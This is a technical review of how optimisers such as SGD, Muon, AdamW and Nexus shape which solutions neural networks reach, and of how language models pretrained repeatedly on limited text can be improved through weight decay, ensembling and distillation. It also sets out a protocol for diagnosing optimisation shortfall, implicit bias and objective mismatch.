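Growth is proportional to σ, so it is slow at first, and the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon, with an exact decomposition and no averaging of gradients, instead follows σ = t² until it reaches s. All patterns then grow at the same rate, so the weakest finish first.

Suppose two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, and gradient descent starts with 0.001 of each. At time 2, it has learned 3.998 of the strong pattern but only 0.05 of the weak one. Simplified Muon has learned 1 of each at time 1 and has learned both fully by time 2. The two time scales depend on the step sizes, so only the order of learning is comparable. Unlike Muon, gradient descent passes close to a saddle point between learning one pattern and the next. The loss is almost flat there, so gradient descent spends most of its time near these points.

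Both methods end at the same solution in this model, so the order matters only if training stops early. If the weak pattern is noise, stopping gradient descent at time 2 leaves out nearly all of it. The order can affect the final solution only if the task has more than one solution.

Dragutinović and colleagues built such a task from seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct output for a number is the same at every destination. The network is linear, with a separate input layer for each source, a separate output layer for each destination and a shared layer in between. They trained it on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. By my calculation from the layer sizes, the network would have 9,024 weights for 56 distinct training examples.

 

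Both SGD and simplified Muon reached zero training loss, but only the network trained with SGD gave correct outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training. A solution that all the combinations share receives gradients from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than separate solutions for each pair. Muon's updates have equal strength in every direction, which removes this advantage, and the network memorised the pairs instead. This is a clear case of implicit bias, because the two solutions have the same training loss. However, the test combinations differ systematically from the training ones, so this is a harder test than ordinary held-out loss.

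The second experiment used full Muon and a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position gave away the digit. They tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with a misleading one. SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher than Muon's or Adam's. At the end of training, when the pixel and the shape disagreed, the SGD network more often followed the shape and the Muon network more often followed the pixel.

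Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. The pixel became the strongest pattern, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the shape alongside it. SGD's preference for strong patterns helps when those patterns carry over to new data. This is consistent with earlier work that found advantages for Muon on data with rare classes.

The evidence from transformers is more fragile. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips, so a skip of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the model also learned the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the skip of 2, but with Muon it did not. Both optimisers failed on −2 after any one of three changes: using cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), adding layer normalisation, or adding the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers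 contain. Language models normally have all three, so the result is a poor guide to them.

### Fresh data and repeated data

How much an optimiser's bias towards certain solutions can affect held-out loss depends on how often training reuses examples. If every batch is new, the loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the held-out loss at that point. The recorded training loss therefore closely tracks the held-out loss, and an optimiser that lowers one also lowers the other. Fitting the chance features of one batch does not lower the loss on the next.

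When data is repeated, memorising can make the two losses diverge. Most of the experiments that favour slower optimisers reuse their data heavily. The counting task, for example, has only 40 different training sequences, made from eight starting numbers and five skips. In 40,000 steps of 512 sequences each, the network saw each one about 512,000 times. Neither Buffelli and colleagues nor Dragutinović and colleagues compared optimisers on fresh and repeated versions of the same data, so how much repetition contributes has not been measured.

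Even with fresh data, two solutions with the same held-out loss can perform differently on other kinds of data. This matters for language models, because developers pretrain them on a broad mixture of text and then use them for particular tasks.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal results

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, compared optimisers on language models with up to 3 billion weights. For the largest model, Muon reached a pretraining loss 0.029 lower than AdamW and an average score on eight benchmarks 2.3 percentage points higher. The curves of benchmark loss against pretraining loss almost completely overlapped for the two optimisers. This suggests that Muon's benefit came from better optimisation, and that its different implicit bias neither helped nor hurt.

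Their own method, Nexus, was designed to find a different solution at the same pretraining loss. The idea is that the best weights for different sources of text, such as mathematics and code, may lie close together or far apart. Suppose each source's loss is a parabola with curvature a, and that the K training sources and the new task are random draws from the same population. If σ² is the average squared distance of the sources' best weights from their mean, then

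expected loss on a new task = expected pretraining loss + aσ²/K

For example, suppose there is one weight, two sources and a curvature of 1. Each task's best weight is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and its lowest loss is 0. The expected pretraining loss is then 0.25, and the expected loss on a new task is 0.75. If all tasks instead had the same best weight and a lowest loss of 0.25, both expected losses would be 0.25. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the expected pretraining loss.

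Training normally adds up gradients from several small batches, all calculated at the same weights, before taking a step. Nexus instead updates a temporary copy of the network after each small batch, so later gradients are calculated at weights that earlier batches have already changed. It then passes the copy's total change in weights to AdamW in place of the gradient. Chen and colleagues show that, approximately and on average, this adds a reward for batches whose gradients point in similar directions. Nexus therefore changes the training objective, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does, although they describe its effect as an implicit bias.

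The table gives the results for the largest model. Pretraining loss is the loss on held-out text from the pretraining mixture, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training run | Optimiser | Pretraining loss | Downstream loss | Average accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% | 44% |
| Standard | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 40.3% | 59% |
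| Twice as long | AdamW | 1.591 | 1.623 | 38.0% | 54% |
| Twice as long | Nexus | 1.588 | 1.593 | 41.7% | 62% |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.572 | 41.0% | 60% |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 1.541 | 43.4% | 59% |

The downstream loss fell by about 0.03 in all three comparisons, several times the difference in pretraining loss. This is good evidence that equal pretraining loss does not guarantee equal downstream results. The evidence from the 15-point gain on GSM8K is much weaker, because the gain disappeared with the cosine schedule. That schedule alone raised AdamW's score from 44% to 60% and lowered the pretraining loss by 0.08. Individual benchmarks are also noisy. AdamW's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 32.8% to 23.4% when training lasted twice as long.

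The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Nexus reduced the measured distance between the final weights and the best weights for the pretraining data by less than 1%. On GSM8K, where accuracy rose most, the similarity between training and task gradients fell. Pushing the method harder increased gradient similarity, but it also raised the pretraining loss to 1.622 and removed most of the gain in accuracy. Nexus also did not work with Muon, and the combination did worse on downstream tasks than Nexus with AdamW.

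These models are not over-parameterised in the usual sense. The largest trained on roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight outside its embedding tables, so it could not have fitted its data exactly. The two solutions also have nearly the same held-out loss on the pretraining mixture, and the advantage of Nexus is that its solution transfers better to other data.

### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

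Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution instead of judging them mainly by speed. In a convex problem with a single minimum, a successful optimiser can only change how quickly training gets there. In a neural network, it also affects which minimum training reaches, and so which function the network learns. This gives developers another way to influence a large pretrained model, whose architecture they can no longer easily change.

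Pascanu and colleagues' main example is forgetting, in which a network that learns several tasks in sequence often loses the earlier ones. Gradient descent treats each weight separately, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself, which may disturb what the network has already learned. Shampoo, an optimiser whose preconditioner accounts for interactions between weights, should do this less. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, tuning each optimiser separately. The networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy at the end, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions than those of networks trained with SGD or AdamW. In another test, the network learned the digits two at a time. Accuracy on earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not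 help.

These examples are presented as closer to thought experiments than to proof of a method, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on Muon. When Shampoo doesn't accumulate past gradients, it takes the same steps as simplified Muon. Yet in the task with seven sources, simplified Muon memorised the training data, and its shared layer had more active dimensions than SGD's. One study measured the network's representations and the other its weights, but together they suggest that an optimiser may not consistently prefer compact solutions across tasks.

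The argument would matter much less in practice if well-tuned optimisers that reached the same loss also behaved alike on every task users care about. The overlapping curves for Muon and AdamW are some evidence of this, but they cover only average downstream loss, so the two could still differ in forgetting or in reliance on spurious features. The argument would also be weaker if small changes to the architecture routinely erased an optimiser's advantage, as happened in the counting task, or if changing the data or the objective produced the same solutions more reliably. Nexus is the best evidence for the argument at a realistic scale, because it was built to change the solution and lowered downstream loss in every comparison without meaningfully changing pretraining loss.

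## Language models trained repeatedly on limited text

Developers have usually pretrained language models on so much text that most of it is used only once. That may change, because the computing power used for pretraining is growing about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They therefore asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power.

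The models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion weights and were trained on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest has seven weights per token and enough room to memorise the text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity measured on random symbols, it could store about 5 billion bits. A fairly good model needs about 5 bits to encode each token, or 1 billion bits for the whole text, so the 300-million-weight model also has just about enough room.

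Kim and colleagues judged models by validation loss, measured on text separate from the training data. They also used this text to choose training settings, so the loss is slightly lower than it would be on truly held-out text. A loss of 3.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−3.5), or 3%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 raises that probability by about a tenth.

### More passes and bigger models

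The usual recipe repeats the text several times with weight decay at 0.1, a default since the 2020 GPT-3 paper. With the 300-million-weight model, extra passes through the text lowered the validation loss at first and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. This is good evidence of objective mismatch, because the network and the text stayed the same.

Bigger models did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of passes over the text for each size, but making the model about ten times larger improved the validation loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than the 600-million one. Training losses varied erratically with model size, probably because the best number of passes was eight for the two smaller models and four for the two larger ones. When every model made four passes, the training loss fell steadily with size,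 but the validation loss still went up. The largest model was also unusual in having only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the 600-million one, which may explain part of its poor result.

### Tuning the weight decay with everything else

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. They started from a guess, raised or lowered one setting at a time (by a factor of two for weight decay and passes, and about three for the learning rate), and kept any change that lowered the validation loss. They stopped when no single change helped.

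| Best setting | 150M weights | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew, much as a well-tuned penalty removes the double-descent peak in linear regression. Each size needed its own tuning, and the loss no longer fell steadily when every size used the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8.

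This search picks training settings by their validation loss and isn't designed to lower the training loss. Its success therefore mainly supports the objective-mismatch explanation, since the remedy was to change the training objective. But strong weight decay may also have helped the optimiser. Kim and colleagues report that under strong weight decay, both the training and validation losses fall slowly at first, then quickly near the end, with the run eventually outperforming the one with weak decay. If the final training loss was lower too, the default recipe also had an optimisation shortfall. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

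### How firm is the limit of 3.43?

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the four tuned models:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. The first term roughly halves whenever the model doubles in size, so the loss approaches 3.43 but never goes below it. They use this limit to compare recipes, on the grounds that someone with unlimited computing power would simply keep enlarging the model.

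The fitted curve gives the 1.4-billion-weight model a loss of about 3.47, only 0.04 above the estimated limit. But the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four points, so it could fit them well even if its shape were wrong. Repeating the fit with other random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but this only tests for noise in the runs. The best-known scaling law for training on fresh text has an exponent of 0.34 instead of 1.02. If the loss followed that slower curve from 600 million weights upwards, the fitted values at 600 million and 1.4 billion would imply a limit of about 3.32. The smaller models don't fit such a curve, so the slope would have to change as models get larger, but no run was large enough to rule this out. Kim and colleagues advise treating their limits as rough estimates.

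The usual recipe would need an estimated 2.09 times as much text to match the tuned 1.4-billion-weight model. This figure is safer because it doesn't depend on a limit.

### Why averaging models works

Kim and colleagues used computing power more effectively by averaging the logits of K separately trained models than by enlarging one model. The K models had different starting weights and data orders. Averaging their logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities they give each token, taking the K-th root and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

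Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two models give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The square roots of the products are 0.424 for the correct token and 0.283 for the other. They add up to 0.707, so after rescaling the correct token gets 0.6. The models' separate losses are 0.105 and 1.609, with a mean of 0.857, but the loss of the combined prediction is only 0.511. The difference, 0.347, is exactly −log 0.707. In general,

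loss of the combined prediction = mean loss of the models − disagreement

where the disagreement is −log of the total before rescaling, averaged over the text. It is zero if the models make identical predictions and positive otherwise. Combining models therefore never does worse than their mean loss, though it can do worse than the best of them.

With 300-million-weight models at their best individual settings, the fitted limit on the loss was 3.34 for averaging ever more models, compared with 3.43 for enlarging a single model. Averaging just three models, with 900 million weights in total, already gave a measured loss below 3.43. This result is firmer than the comparison of the two limits because only one of its figures is extrapolated.

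The best settings for a single model were not the best for a member of a group. Compared with those settings, doubling the passes and halving the weight decay raised a single model's loss from 3.57 to 3.71 but lowered the group's limit to 3.27. By the identity above, the limit fell because the members' disagreement at the limit rose from 0.23 to 0.44, which more than offset the 0.14 rise in their mean loss.

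More overfitted models disagree more because each fits different chance patterns in the text, depending on its initial weights and the order of its training data. Averaging reduces the resulting errors and keeps what the models have in common. Kim and colleagues favour a related explanation from a 2023 paper by Allen-Zhu and Li. When several features of the data are each enough to get most answers right, a single network tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Separate training seems essential, since ten models trained jointly as one beat a single model by only 0.02 in an early experiment.

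Enlarging the members as well as adding more of them gives an estimated loss limit of 3.17. This estimate is much less certain, because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The best group actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

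None of the three causes directly explains the advantage of averaging several networks' predictions, because the average is not a setting of one network's weights. Averaging the weights instead produced models that scored close to chance on benchmarks.

### Putting the average back into one network

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others, can give a single network much of the benefit of combining several. Kim and colleagues generated text from eight 300-million-weight models, then trained a new model of the same size on one part real text to nine parts generated text. The eight models together had a loss of 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, which is 83% of their improvement over the best directly trained model of that size.

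This result is relevant to why training misses better solutions, because a network of 300 million weights has a setting that beats the 3.57 found by direct training. That setting also beats the estimated limit for directly trained single models of any size. The generated text came from models trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so it added no new human text.

Objective mismatch is the most likely cause, because the generated text changed the training objective. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because nobody scored both solutions on the original objective. The distilled model was also trained on far more tokens, about 33 billion including repeats, compared with 3.3 billion for the directly trained model.

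A model can even outperform a teacher of the same size. A new model trained on real text mixed with text generated by a single teacher reached a loss of 3.43, compared with the teacher's 3.71. The real text was essential, since a model trained only on the generated text ended at 4.07. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory treats this kind of distillation as a hidden form of averaging between the teacher and the newly started student.

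The gains carried over to three question-answering benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues looked at only after choosing their recipes. Their best group of models beat the best model trained with the default weight decay by over 9% on average. They also continued training an existing 3-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained conventionally on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. Stronger weight decay did not help in the mathematics experiment, so it does not help in every case of repeated data.

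### When strong weight decay costs more than it saves

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured when the extra weight decay is worth having. A widely used earlier law for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues, allowed repetition to become useless but never harmful, so it could not describe the rising losses. Lovelace and colleagues added a term for overfitting to the standard scaling law. In its simplest form,

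loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where N is the number of weights, U the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The next two terms are the costs of a small model and of too little training. The last term is the cost of overfitting, and it disappears when R is zero. A model with 1 billion weights that makes five passes over 100 million tokens pays 40P. Halving the model and doubling the text would cut that to 10P.

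Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but in single-pass training it gave a higher loss at every compute budget. This makes sense if weight decay helps by correcting objective mismatch, because fresh text leaves little mismatch to correct and the penalty mostly hinders training.

To test the law, they used a fuller version of it to choose the best model size and number of passes for each budget, then trained those models. The table shows their results converted to losses.

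| Different tokens | Budget (arithmetic operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 250 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| 500 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 500 million | 30 × 10¹⁸ | 2.90 | 2.81 |

With 250 million tokens, more than tripling the computation barely lowered the loss under weak weight decay but lowered it by 0.12 under strong decay. Doubling the text at the same budget of 10¹⁹ operations removed the advantage of strong decay. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate for both strengths, so tuning it separately for each might shift the point where one overtakes the other.

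A fixed weight decay, however strong, eventually fails too. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) show that the law fitted by Lovelace and colleagues predicts that, for 100 million tokens, the best attainable loss rises with computation beyond a modest amount of computation. They attribute this partly to using the same weight decay for every run. From searches at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes, they derived a rule for adjusting it. Doubling the model size multiplies the best weight decay by about 1.3, doubling the number of passes multiplies it by 1.6, and doubling the amount of text divides it by 1.8.

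On 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues' reproduction of the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations. Adjusting the weight decay and averaging several models gave 3.27 at that budget and under 3.20 at ten times that budget. With adjusted weight decay alone, the loss of single models still rose at the largest budgets. They estimate that training two or more models on this amount of text becomes worthwhile from about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

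### Hiding part of the text

Another way to change the objective is to make memorising harder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, minimise

loss on the original text + c × loss on the same text with random tokens hidden

where c sets the strength of the second term. A model that recognises a training passage by a rare name can recall what comes next without learning anything useful. Hiding tokens at random makes such cues unreliable.

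They tested this on 100 million tokens, with weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the text already tuned. At 1.4 billion weights, the extra term lowered the validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain was only about 0.006 at 72 million weights, but it appeared at every size and with all five random seeds. They estimate that with 200 to 400 million training tokens, adding the term helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. This is modest but fairly clean evidence of objective mismatch, because only the objective changed and the gain was largest in the most over-parameterised models.

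Xu and colleagues also studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. These models had appeared to do better than ordinary ones, mostly because the ordinary model in the original comparison was overfitting. With weight decay at 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million weights had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the small remaining difference doesn't show that the ordinary model is better.

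### Batch size and the order of the text

Changing the batch size leaves the objective unchanged, but it had a larger effect than hiding tokens. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the loss fell from 3.124 with 512 sequences per batch to 2.977 with 64. Batches smaller than 64 sequences did worse.

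The training losses show two causes. Early on, the batch of 512 had a higher training loss than the batch of 64 because it takes fewer steps per pass, which is an optimisation shortfall. Later its training loss fell below that of the batch of 64, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. The batch of 16 also ended with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than the batch of 64. In both cases the solution that fitted the training text better predicted new text worse, as objective mismatch implies. Min suggests that the noise in small batches limits overfitting until the batches are so small that the extra steps outweigh this effect. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. It also can't isolate implicit bias, because the solutions had different training losses.

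The way the text is repeated matters as well:

| What changes between passes | Loss, batch of 64 | Loss, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Order of the sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Grouping of documents into sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 |

Kim and colleagues used the first method, so their single-model losses could probably be improved. Min reached a loss of 2.946 by regrouping the documents, using the same weights to read tokens in and predict them, and applying weight decay to those weights. The best number of passes over the data rose from 20 to 32.

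In these runs, with batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 remained the best choice from the first pass through the text until the loss stopped improving. Kim and colleagues needed 3.2, about thirty times the default, at the same batch size and nearly the same model size, but they had only a fifth as much text. Their result therefore comes from one case of severe data shortage and doesn't establish a general setting.

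The balance may also depend on architecture. All of Min's models use every weight for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some, and according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), they overfit more to repeated data.

### Slowrun and q0

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public benchmark for this problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation, and the lowest validation loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that a group of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, performed as well as a standard model would after training on a billion tokens.

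In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, improved on this with a cheaper way to produce a group of models. Each model has 18 weights per training token. The method works as follows:

1. Train in cycles of two passes. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate and weak weight decay, which move the model to a new region, and ends with a low learning rate and strong weight decay, which let it settle. Save a copy, called a snapshot, at the end of every cycle.
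2. After the first few cycles, train the model to match the previous snapshot's probabilities as well as the real text.
3. Choose how much weight to give each snapshot by minimising the loss of their combined predictions on text kept out of training.

| Method | Total passes | Validation loss | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| q0, two runs, 128 snapshots | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
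| q0, five runs, 480 snapshots | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

The method performed as well as the eight separate models after about 56 passes. Matching the previous snapshot accounts for much of the gain, since the loss at 256 passes was 3.028 without it. Matching made successive snapshots more alike, but the improvement in each one outweighed the reduced disagreement between them.

The third step again shows that the most useful models in a group are not always the ones that perform best alone. When Mandal and colleagues limited the group to eight snapshots, the learned weights selected only two of the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six selected were clearly worse alone but compensated for errors that the rest shared.

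Averaging models does not make up for training them too little. With a budget of four passes, a single model reached 3.365, while the average of four separate models trained for one pass each reached only 3.687. Each of the four was under-optimised, and the disagreement between them was not enough to offset this. The best use of four passes was to train one model for three and then average four snapshots taken during the last, which gave 3.326.

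The losses of 2.987 here and just under 3.20 in Baron and colleagues' work both come from training on 100 million tokens, but they do not show which method is better, because the largest q0 experiment used much bigger models and at least ten times the computation. Its benefit is also less certain outside the validation text. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 64.4% for the eight separate models to 66.0%, with a standard error of about one percentage point on each benchmark.

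Each prediction requires running every snapshot in the group, so using all 480 would take far too much computation for most purposes. Mandal and colleagues point out that distillation could compress the group into one model, but they did not try it, so it is unknown whether a single network of 1.8 billion weights can hold a solution as good as the group's.

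## How to compare two solutions fairly

Objective mismatch is the most likely explanation for the advantage of Kim and colleagues' distilled model, but it is unconfirmed because nobody scored the distilled and directly trained models on the original objective. Scoring each finished model this way would do much to settle the question and would take very little compute compared with training.

### The protocol

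These steps collect the numbers needed to tell the three causes apart:

1. Use the same architecture and training examples for both methods. Where possible, also use the same starting weights and the same order of examples.
2. Write down the training objective, including the strength of any penalty.
3. Tune each method over its own range of settings, with the same number of trial runs. If the best value is at the edge of a range, widen the range and search again.
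4. Choose the settings by their loss on validation examples.
5. Repeat the chosen settings with several random seeds and keep every run, including the failures.
6. Score each final network on all the training examples and on test examples that played no part in any choice. Record the training loss, the penalty, the objective and the held-out loss.

The last step requires recalculating the training loss, because the loss that software prints during a run is an average over batches, each scored with the weights at that moment, and it often includes dropout. If training randomly crops or flips images, those changes are part of the objective, so both networks need to be scored on the same fixed set of altered images.

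Both networks also need to be scored on the same objective, even if their training runs used different penalties. This should be the objective used to train the selected solution, because the question is what that training procedure failed to find.

AdamW complicates comparisons of penalised loss, the training loss plus λ × w² for each weight w. At each step it subtracts s × m/√v from w and, separately, s × λ × w. It therefore settles where m/√v is about −λw, whereas the slope of the training loss is −2λw at a minimum of the penalised loss. AdamW rescales the slope but not the decay, so these conditions generally give different weights. It is therefore safer to report the training loss and the squared size of the weights separately than to treat a worse penalised loss as poor optimisation.

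### From the records to a cause

In this invented example, the alternative solution stays the same, and the selected solution is worse on new data in each of three cases.

| Solution | Training loss | Penalty | Objective | Held-out loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 | |
| Selected, case A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.40 | Optimisation shortfall |
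| Selected, case B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.40 | Implicit bias |
| Selected, case C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 | Objective mismatch |

Case B shows why the comparison should use the full objective. The two solutions have equal objectives, but the selected one has the lower training loss, so comparing training loss alone would suggest mismatch.

In case A, a better objective value was attainable, but reaching it might not remove the whole difference in held-out loss. We could test this by training the selected network for longer, or with better settings, until its objective also reaches 0.07. If its held-out loss falls to 0.30, the shortfall in the objective explains the whole difference. If it falls only to 0.38, better optimisation accounts for 0.02 of the difference and implicit bias for the other 0.08.

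Case C is also less certain than it looks, because comparing two solutions can't rule out a third with an objective of 0.04 and a held-out loss of 0.30. If such a solution existed, the problem would be which of the best-optimised solutions training reached. Mismatch becomes more likely if many different runs reach an objective of about 0.04 and all do badly on new data.

Failing to find a significant difference between two scores does not show that they are equal. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained twelve combinations of architecture and optimiser to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, with 13 seeds each. Test errors were about 0.58, and 7 of the 66 pairs differed significantly. They also tested whether each pair's difference was smaller than a stated margin. No pair passed at a margin of 0.001, 31 passed at 0.005 and 45 passed at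 0.010. Anyone who wants to diagnose implicit bias should therefore choose the margin for the objective before looking at the results.

Two networks with equal errors can also compute different functions. In a further 36 runs, Cortesi and colleagues gave the optimisers identical starting weights and data order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching optimisers changed the predictions more than repeating either optimiser's training did. The predictions typically differed by 5% to 17% of the usual forecast error, while the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. It is therefore worth saving each network's predictions as well as its loss.

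### Starting from the better solution, and varying the width

If the cause is still unclear, we can run the original training procedure starting from the better solution and see whether training stays there. The runs that started from correct networks for formal languages were tests of this kind.

| Objective | Held-out loss | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Training can keep this solution but doesn't find it from an ordinary start |
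| Falls | Rises | Objective mismatch |
| Stays the same | Rises | Implicit bias towards a worse solution |
| Rises | Rises | The steps are probably too large or too noisy |

In the first row, the cause is a shortfall if the better solution has a lower objective value than the selected one, and implicit bias if the two values are equal.

The last row is not evidence against the solution, though it is easy to read it that way. A gradient descent step of size s near a minimum with curvature a multiplies the distance from that minimum by 1 − s × a. With a curvature of 30 and a step size of 0.1, the factor is −2, so each step doubles the distance, even if the minimum is the best one. With a step size of 0.01, the factor is 0.7, and the weights return to the minimum.

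Adam's running averages start empty, so its first step moves every weight that has a gradient by the full step size. In a network with a million weights and a step size of 0.001, that is a total distance of 1, which may be enough to leave a narrow minimum. Starting with a very small step size and raising it gradually avoids this.

Changing the width gives less direct evidence. If a narrow network gets stuck because its neurons start with the wrong patterns, widening it should shrink the differences in both the objective and the held-out loss. If the objectives become equal but the held-out losses still differ, implicit bias is the more likely explanation. But a wider network can represent more functions and may need different settings, so each width needs its own tuning.

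A fair comparison of two solutions needs their training losses as well as their training accuracies. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, on 10,000 handwritten digits, widening a network from 8 to 32 neurons per layer raised its training accuracy from 97.1% to 100% and its test accuracy from 89.7% to 95.4%. Widening it further, to 512, raised test accuracy to 96.9%. Training accuracy was already 100%, so it can't explain this last gain. A lower training loss could, but the results don't include training loss.

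On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 32.9% to 27.6% when a small convolutional network doubled in width, then rose at larger widths. The paper interprets the dip as the double-descent peak in test error, which occurs where the network can only just fit its training data. But training accuracy at that width was only 45.8%, and test accuracy had a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points across seeds. Some runs probably failed to train, in which case poor optimisation caused the dip.

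### When to stop each run

A comparison also depends on when each run stops.

| Runs have equal | What the comparison shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss or objective | Whether the methods choose different solutions at the same level of optimisation | The cost of getting there, and whether one method could go lower |
| Steps | Which method makes more progress per update | The cost of each update and how many examples it uses |
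| Compute | Which method makes better use of a fixed budget | Whether the worse method would catch up with more training |

Comparing solutions at the same objective value is the best way to detect implicit bias, but it can remove part of the effect under study, as it did in the draw-and-check experiments. To look for a shortfall, we should let both runs continue until the objective stops improving. Developers choosing an optimiser usually care most about how the solutions compare at equal compute.

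To match two runs on training loss, it is fairer to give the faster optimiser a shorter run with its own complete learning-rate schedule than to take a checkpoint partway through its full run. The learning rate is still high at that checkpoint, and the loss often drops quickly as the learning rate falls at the end of a run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of two optimisers can change during this final phase.

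### Do adaptive optimisers generalise worse?

A long-running dispute over Adam shows how much the tuning range matters. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Ashia Wilson et al., 2017) argued that methods that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam and RMSProp, find solutions that generalise worse than those SGD finds.

This provably happens in a specially constructed linear problem. Each label is +1 or −1. The first input is the label itself, and the next two inputs are always 1. Each example also has private inputs that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. An example labelled +1 has one private input, and an example labelled −1 has five. Only the first input helps to classify new data.

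With six positive and four negative examples, the model has 29 weights for ten examples. Starting from zero, both kinds of method fit the training labels exactly:

| Method | Weight on the first input | Weight on each constant input | Output for a new +1 example | Output for a new −1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.93 | −0.58 |
| Adam or RMSProp | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

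The adaptive methods divide each slope by its size, so an input that appears in only one example gets as much weight as the first input, which appears in all ten. As a result, they classify every new example as positive. Both solutions have zero training loss, so the difference between them comes from implicit bias.

The experiments on real tasks are less clear. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60%. But by the end of training SGD also fitted the training data better, so a shortfall in optimisation could explain the difference. In one of two sentence-parsing tasks, Adam had one of the best training scores but the worst score on development data, the separate text used to choose settings. A shortfall can't explain that result, which leaves implicit bias or objective mismatch.

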